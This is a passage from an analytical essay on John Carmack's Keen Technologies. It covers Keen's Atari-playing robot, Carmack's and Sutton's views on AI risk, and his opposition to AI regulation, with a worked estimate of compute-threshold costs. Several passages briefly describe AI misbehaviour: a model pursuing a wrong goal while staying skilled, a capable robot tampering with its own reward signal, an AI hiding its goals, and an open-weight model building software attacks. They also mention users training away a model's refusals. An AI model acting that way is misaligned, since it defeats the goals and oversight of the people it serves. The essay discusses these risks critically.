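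The public hasn't waited for a toddler-level AI before debating these risks either. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning and millions of people learned that leading AI researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. These odds are personal judgments that nobody can check against past cases. Carmack had hoped that people would have this debate once they knew what they were talking about, but they are having it now, with language models in mind.

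### What Keen has built

Keen's published research is a long way from anything that could threaten anyone. Its main public project is a robot that plays Atari, which Carmack presented at the Upper Bound conference in 2025. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026), which Carmack and Sutton co-wrote, describes the robot in detail. Three small motors push the joystick and button of an ordinary Atari controller, a camera captures the game from a five-inch screen, and the learning runs on a desktop computer. The whole system costs less than $1,000 and reacts in about 165 milliseconds, roughly as fast as a person, not counting the time the AI needs to choose its move.

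The purpose is to make an AI learn in an environment that keeps running while it chooses a move. In most research of this kind, the game pauses until the AI has moved. Keen's robot learned six games, including Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, in sessions of five and a half hours each. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene.

The team then took what the AI had learned in six hours on one robot and tried it on a second robot of identical design. The AI played worse on all six games. In Pong it moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. In tests on two games, it improved when the team let it keep learning on the new robot. This is a useful finding about how brittle learned behavior can be, but the Pong player still had the right goal and had lost some of its skill. Alignment researchers worry about something close to the opposite, an AI like the CoinRun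 player that stays skilled while pursuing the wrong goal.

The only safety mechanism in the paper protects the motors. A short program checks the current in each motor, and if it goes too high, the program makes the motor hold its position and cuts its power for a thousandth of a second. The AI has no control over this. Javed and colleagues suggest that similar reflexes could stop learning robots from damaging themselves.

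The setup also illustrates why control over the reward may not last. The robot gets its reward through the camera, from printed-looking patterns beside the game that stand for plus one, zero or minus one. Keen's robot can only move a joystick, so it has to play well to see a plus one, but a more capable robot with a free hand might hold up the right pattern itself. A company that hopes to scale up from here would eventually have to deal with this problem, though it isn't a flaw in an Atari experiment.

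Keen doesn't seem to have published an alignment program. Carmack's views may be the reason, but that is an inference. In the conversation where he told Fridman that he had just signed the terms for Keen's investment, he also said that he wouldn't fund safety work. He was talking about his own money, though, and hasn't said that the company avoids safety work as a matter of policy. Keen also has nothing to align yet by Carmack's standard, and a team of about six might leave safety work out simply because it's small, or might discuss it without publishing anything.

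What Keen would do if it succeeded is a more pressing question. The first toddler-level AI would run on a private company's computers, and the people who saw it first would have a lot of money at stake in the next step. Carmack's signal would start a public debate only if they told the public, and he hasn't described any plan for that.

Carmack changes his mind when an experiment gives him a reason to. In 2022 he told Fridman that researchers who insisted on physical robots were tying "a huge weight to their ankles", and that he would almost write them off in the race to AGI. By 2025 he was building a physical robot himself, and Amii summarized his talk as arguing that only the messiness of the real world can produce robust intelligent agents. His opinion of safety work could have changed as much without anyone outside Keen knowing.

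### Sutton's different reasons

When Carmack and Sutton announced their partnership in September 2023, their statements were about method. Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive to counter industry ‘groupthink’*, presented it as a challenge to the rest of the field. In the announcement from Amii, Carmack complained of "fashions that may yet hinder important breakthroughs", and Sutton said they shared a view of what it takes to create an artificial mind. Neither mentioned risk. Amii's chief executive called both men optimistic about AI's future. That July, as Thubron noted, OpenAI had warned that AI smarter than people could cause human extinction and said it was putting together a team to work on the danger. Sutskever, who had given Carmack his reading list, was one of that team's two leaders. (OpenAI dissolved it within a year, so an announced program doesn't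 guarantee much either.)

Sutton's outlook is more radical than Carmack's. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported a May 2023 speech in which he spoke of creating "new beings that are as intelligent and powerful as we are now" as part of a longstanding human goal. In September 2025, while still working with Keen, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that digital intelligence or augmented humans will inevitably succeed people as they are today. He argued that no single body speaks for humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings gain resources and power over time. He thought people could choose to see such AIs as their offspring and take pride in them.

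Sutton's reasoning is close to that of people who expect a catastrophe. He agrees with them that AI will end up with the power, and disagrees mainly about whether that is bad. Carmack has never publicly gone that far. He talks about "welcoming artificial beings into our community", with people still ordering their services from a website. So the two men could work together and have quite different reasons for not worrying about AI risk, and Sutton's reasons shouldn't be taken as Keen's.

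Carmack thinks safety can wait because the first AGI will need thousands of scarce GPUs. Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, could also undercut that reasoning. Constantin reports that it wants to build an agent that learns continuously on about 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses or a phone charger supplies. If Sutton gets anywhere near that target, the agent won't need thousands of GPUs.

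## Carmack's opposition to restrictions on AI

In November 2023 Carmack signed a letter to President Joe Biden opposing parts of the government's new AI policy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz organized the letter in response to an executive order Biden had signed on 30 October. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed too, as did the economist Tyler Cowen and, according to the Press Herald, the heads of the e-commerce company Shopify and the French AI developer Mistral.

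Biden's order used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to an AI model. Companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the model's parameters, and how the model performed in safety tests. They didn't need permission to train or release the model. The order also called for a study of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

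The signers feared that worse restrictions would follow. Colin McNamara, an engineer who says he was one of them, wrote in *Open Source AI* (2023) that they mainly objected to the order's broad definitions, which he thought would hold back the people who build and share open models. They had some reason to worry. The order defined the models of concern as those with at least tens of billions of parameters that were easy to adapt to dangerous uses, which could describe many models. The 10^26 figure was also temporary, and the commerce secretary could change it. But McNamara also wrote that the signers wanted to keep talking to the administration, which is a milder request than asking it not to regulate AI.

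Some critics also doubted the motives of the big AI companies that had welcomed regulation. Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of the venture firm, called parts of the order "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" in an interview for Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's leading companies shape the rules to their own advantage, for instance by supporting requirements that only they can afford to meet.

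### Would the order have reached Keen?

The cost of training a model at the threshold is easy to estimate. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run project might get 40% of that, or 4×10^14. This estimate assumes that renting one costs $2 an hour.

1. 10^26 operations at 4×10^14 a second take 2.5×10^11 seconds on one GPU, or about 69 million hours.
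2. At $2 an hour, that comes to $139 million.

With 10,000 GPUs the job would take more than nine months. If Carmack had spent all of the $20 million Keen had raised on renting GPUs, he would have reached about a seventh of the threshold. In 2023 many customers paid more than $2, so he would probably have fallen further short. Companies also had to report any data center whose chips could together do 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. By the same arithmetic a company could reach that threshold for $139,000, but Keen was working on Atari games.

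So the order wouldn't have required anything of Keen, and Carmack can't have signed to spare his company the paperwork. The calculation also weakens the charge of regulatory capture, at least for the reporting rule, because only companies that could spend $100 million or more on a single model had to report.

The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s AI executive order slams small entities* raised a better objection. Many startups fine-tune an open-weight model, which means they train it a little further for their own purpose. The order didn't specify whether the original developer's computation counted toward the startup's total. If it did, a company could cross the threshold without doing much computation itself. With the models of the time, though, this was still a long way off. The largest version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, took somewhat less than 10^24 operations, so a startup that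 fine-tuned it would have started below 1% of the threshold.

A fixed threshold comes to apply to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If cost-efficiency improves by 53% a year, the rate implied by the price data discussed earlier, it will improve sevenfold in about four and a half years, and 10^26 operations will then cost $20 million. Regulators can raise the threshold, but it won't rise automatically.

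The government never imposed the restrictions on open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which ran the study, used *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models Widely Available* to ask for public comment on the dangers, including disinformation and fake sexual images of real people. In July 2024 it recommended that the government monitor the risks without restricting the models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House then invited comments on a new AI plan, on topics including open-source development, according to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan*. The finished plan encouraged open-weight models.

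### The claim that researchers can see inside AI models

AI models are often called black boxes because their developers can see all of the numbers inside but mostly can't tell what the numbers mean or why they lead to a particular answer. The sentence in the letter that caused the most trouble was the claim that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

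The letter's claim was false. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, traces it to the firm's submission to the UK Parliament. The page quotes Neel Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, as saying that almost anyone in machine learning should have known better. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told a US Senate forum nearly the same thing in December 2023 (*Written Statement of Martin Casado*). He later admitted under pressure that it wasn't true.

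Carmack explained that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". The quotations come from campaigners who want to stop the kind of work he does, but they are specific and make him seem fairly candid. They also make the letter poor evidence of his reasoning, because he supported its purpose but would not necessarily defend any particular sentence.

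But the mistake mattered to the argument. Casado argued for open-source AI on the grounds that thousands or even millions of people can go over each line of open code and find the flaws. This is a good argument about ordinary software, which programmers can read, but a model's parameters are billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. The letter's argument would apply to AI only if the black-box problem had been solved.

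A weaker version of the argument still holds, because outsiders can at least experiment on an open-weight model. If Anyone Builds It describes how the research laboratory Transluce did this with a small version of Meta's Llama, which answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that parts of the model associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses were unusually active, and in a calendar or a Bible 9.11 does come after 9.9. When they suppressed that activity, the model got the answer right. They could do this because Meta had released the parameters. But tracing one error about decimals took a research team and a specially built tool, which is much harder to arrange than having many volunteers read through code.

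In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called understanding the inside of AI systems a "tantalizing possibility" that people might achieve before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. Such understanding is one of the main ways researchers hope to catch an AI that is hiding the wrong goal, so Carmack's lack of interest is notable, but half a sentence is too little evidence to conclude much about his view.

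### Open-weight models since the letter

There are good reasons to release a model's parameters even though nobody can read them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) list outside oversight, faster progress and less concentrated control over AI, and weigh these against the risks. The most awkward risk is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and a user with modest skills can train away its refusals. By contrast, a company that sells access to a closed model can at least ban a customer.

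This had become a practical matter by 2026, because GLM 5.3, the model that built attacks on Firefox, is open-weight. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Firefox's developer Mozilla, still argues that openness favors defenders, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* He may be right over years, since defenders can use the same models to find flaws in their own software. But attackers have the advantage in the days between a fix's release and its installation, and an AI that cheaply turns fixes into attacks, as GLM 5.3 did, makes those days more dangerous.

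The debate over regulation no longer divides neatly into large companies on one side and open models on the other. In 2023, critics of regulation accused OpenAI and Microsoft of trying to use it to keep out new competitors. In July 2026, both companies signed an industry letter defending open-weight models, as TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta* reported. The Trump administration had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's Fable 5 by asking it millions of questions and training on the answers. Moonshot denied this. In the text that Microsoft published, the signers agreed that unlawful copying was a real problem but wanted narrow legal remedies instead of sweeping restrictions.

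### Data centers and nuclear power

In a post on X on 23 June 2026, Carmack criticized campaigns to stop the construction of data centers. He compared them to the opposition to nuclear power, which he thought people had strangled "based on vibes". He also argued that the demand for AI shows its value.

Carmack has a strong case that fear of nuclear power did harm. Per unit of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power, mostly through air pollution, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. When Germany closed reactors after Fukushima, it burned more coal in their place, and the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

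But nuclear power had problems besides vibes. American utilities were canceling reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, because costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost around $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate, and opened seven years late. Defenders of nuclear power blame much of the expense on frightened regulators. They're partly right, but builders also made plenty of ordinary mistakes.

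The comparison with data centers is weaker still, because many of the objections to them concern measurable effects. PJM runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states. Its independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of securing power supplies for 2025–26 to demand from data centers, and households pay part of that in their bills. In Memphis, people living near xAI's Colossus 1 complained about the gas turbines that the company ran there, at first without air permits. Other opponents point to water use, noise, or tax breaks for buildings that employ few people once they open. Some of these complaints are exaggerated, but residents who object to higher electricity bills are reacting to more than vibes.

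Carmack could reply that a better power contract would fix most of this, and that stopping construction is the wrong response to a billing problem. That would be a good reply to the local complaints, but a weaker one to people who want to slow construction because they think AI itself is dangerous. Anyone can compare the deaths from decades of nuclear power with those from coal. No such record exists for AI more capable than people, so the public's overestimate of nuclear danger is only weak evidence that it is overestimating the danger of AI.

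His argument from demand has a similar gap. If somebody freely pays $100 for an AI service, it is presumably worth at least $100 to them. Suppose it is worth $130 to them and costs the company $80 to provide, so buyer and seller together gain $50. If the data center also adds $20 to the neighbors' bills, everyone together is still $30 better off. If it adds $60, everyone together is $10 worse off, but the demand is the same. Demand reflects what the service is worth to its buyers and leaves out harm to others, including a small chance of catastrophe.

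If a data center adds $60 to its neighbors' bills, the obvious remedy is to make its owner pay the $60, rather than ban construction, and let the owner build if the project would still make money. Carmack's argument is much stronger against a complete ban on construction than against such a rule.

### Game jobs and open-source code

Carmack has also argued with people who want others to refuse AI voluntarily. His April 2025 post comparing AI to power tools was a reply to a critic of Microsoft's AI-generated imitation of Quake 2, a game Carmack had helped write. The critic called the imitation "disgusting" and feared that it would put developers out of work, according to Techdirt's *John Carmack: Calm Down About Video Game AI Tech Demos, Folks*. Carmack answered that the critic had misunderstood the demonstration, and that building better tools "is central to all the progress in computers".

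In the extract that Willison preserves, Carmack called it an open question whether there would be more game developers or fewer. Game development could go the way of farming, where machines let a tiny fraction of the old workforce feed everyone, or it could be like social media, where small creators flourished. He expected dedicated teams to go on making the best games, even once anyone could get a playable one by typing a request. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, was more optimistic and argued that competition would push companies to make better games with the new tools, which usually means more jobs. That depends on players wanting enough additional games to keep developers busy, and players have limited time.

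Carmack conceded a lot by using farming as an example. Farm work fell from about 40% of American employment in 1900 to under 2% today. The country became richer, but that was little comfort to a farmer who lost the farm in 1930. His post is good advice for a developer deciding whether to learn AI tools, but it doesn't address what a government should do for people who learn them and still lose their jobs.

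In March 2026, Carmack addressed programmers who object to AI companies training models on open-source code, in a post that drew nearly 200 comments on the forum Hacker News within two hours. According to commenters there, he considered his open-source game releases a gift and didn't much mind what people did with them.

Critics replied that other programmers had attached conditions to their code. The GPL, a common open-source license that Carmack himself used for Doom and Quake, lets anyone sell the software but requires people who distribute a modified version to share their changes. Whether a model trained on such code counts as a modified version is a disputed legal question. If it doesn't, a company can get much of the benefit of the code without meeting the condition. Commenters pointed out that Carmack released the code for his games after the games had made their money, which puts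 him in a different position from a volunteer who maintains a program for years and hopes it will lead to paid work. Several brought up his stake in Keen.

His own attitude is generous, and several commenters shared it, but it can't resolve the question for people who never meant their code as an unconditional gift. One of his defenders made the better argument that companies have always made money from open-source software such as Linux, and that most of its authors chose licenses that allow this.

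### How much regulation he opposes

These statements point in the same direction, but they don't add up to opposition to all AI regulation. The 2023 letter concerned one executive order, the data-center post was about stopping construction, and the posts on jobs and code were mainly about what other people should accept. Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, who also signed the letter, wrote that "AI regulation is a terrible idea", but signing the same letter doesn't commit Carmack to that view. Carmack could support a rule that made data centers pay for their own power lines, or one that required companies to report accidents, without contradicting any of these statements.

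Andreessen Horowitz's later campaigns don't reveal Carmack's views either. In August 2024 the firm wrote to the California senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, his bill to require safety plans from developers of the most expensive models. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and specified that a fine-tuned model's total includes its original training. The law's strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

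Federal policy has since become harder to describe. In June 2026 Trump signed an order for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models for up to 30 days before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that the Commerce Department used export controls that same month to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and didn't let them return until 1 July. The article also reports that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

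The complaint about small companies is more convincing against this arrangement than it was in 2023. Techdirt reports that secrecy around the framework has kept important parts of it from smaller AI startups, and asks how Andreessen Horowitz can reconcile its support for Trump with a system that is worse for such companies than Biden's was. Under Biden's order, a company of Keen's size could use a published threshold to quickly calculate whether it was covered.
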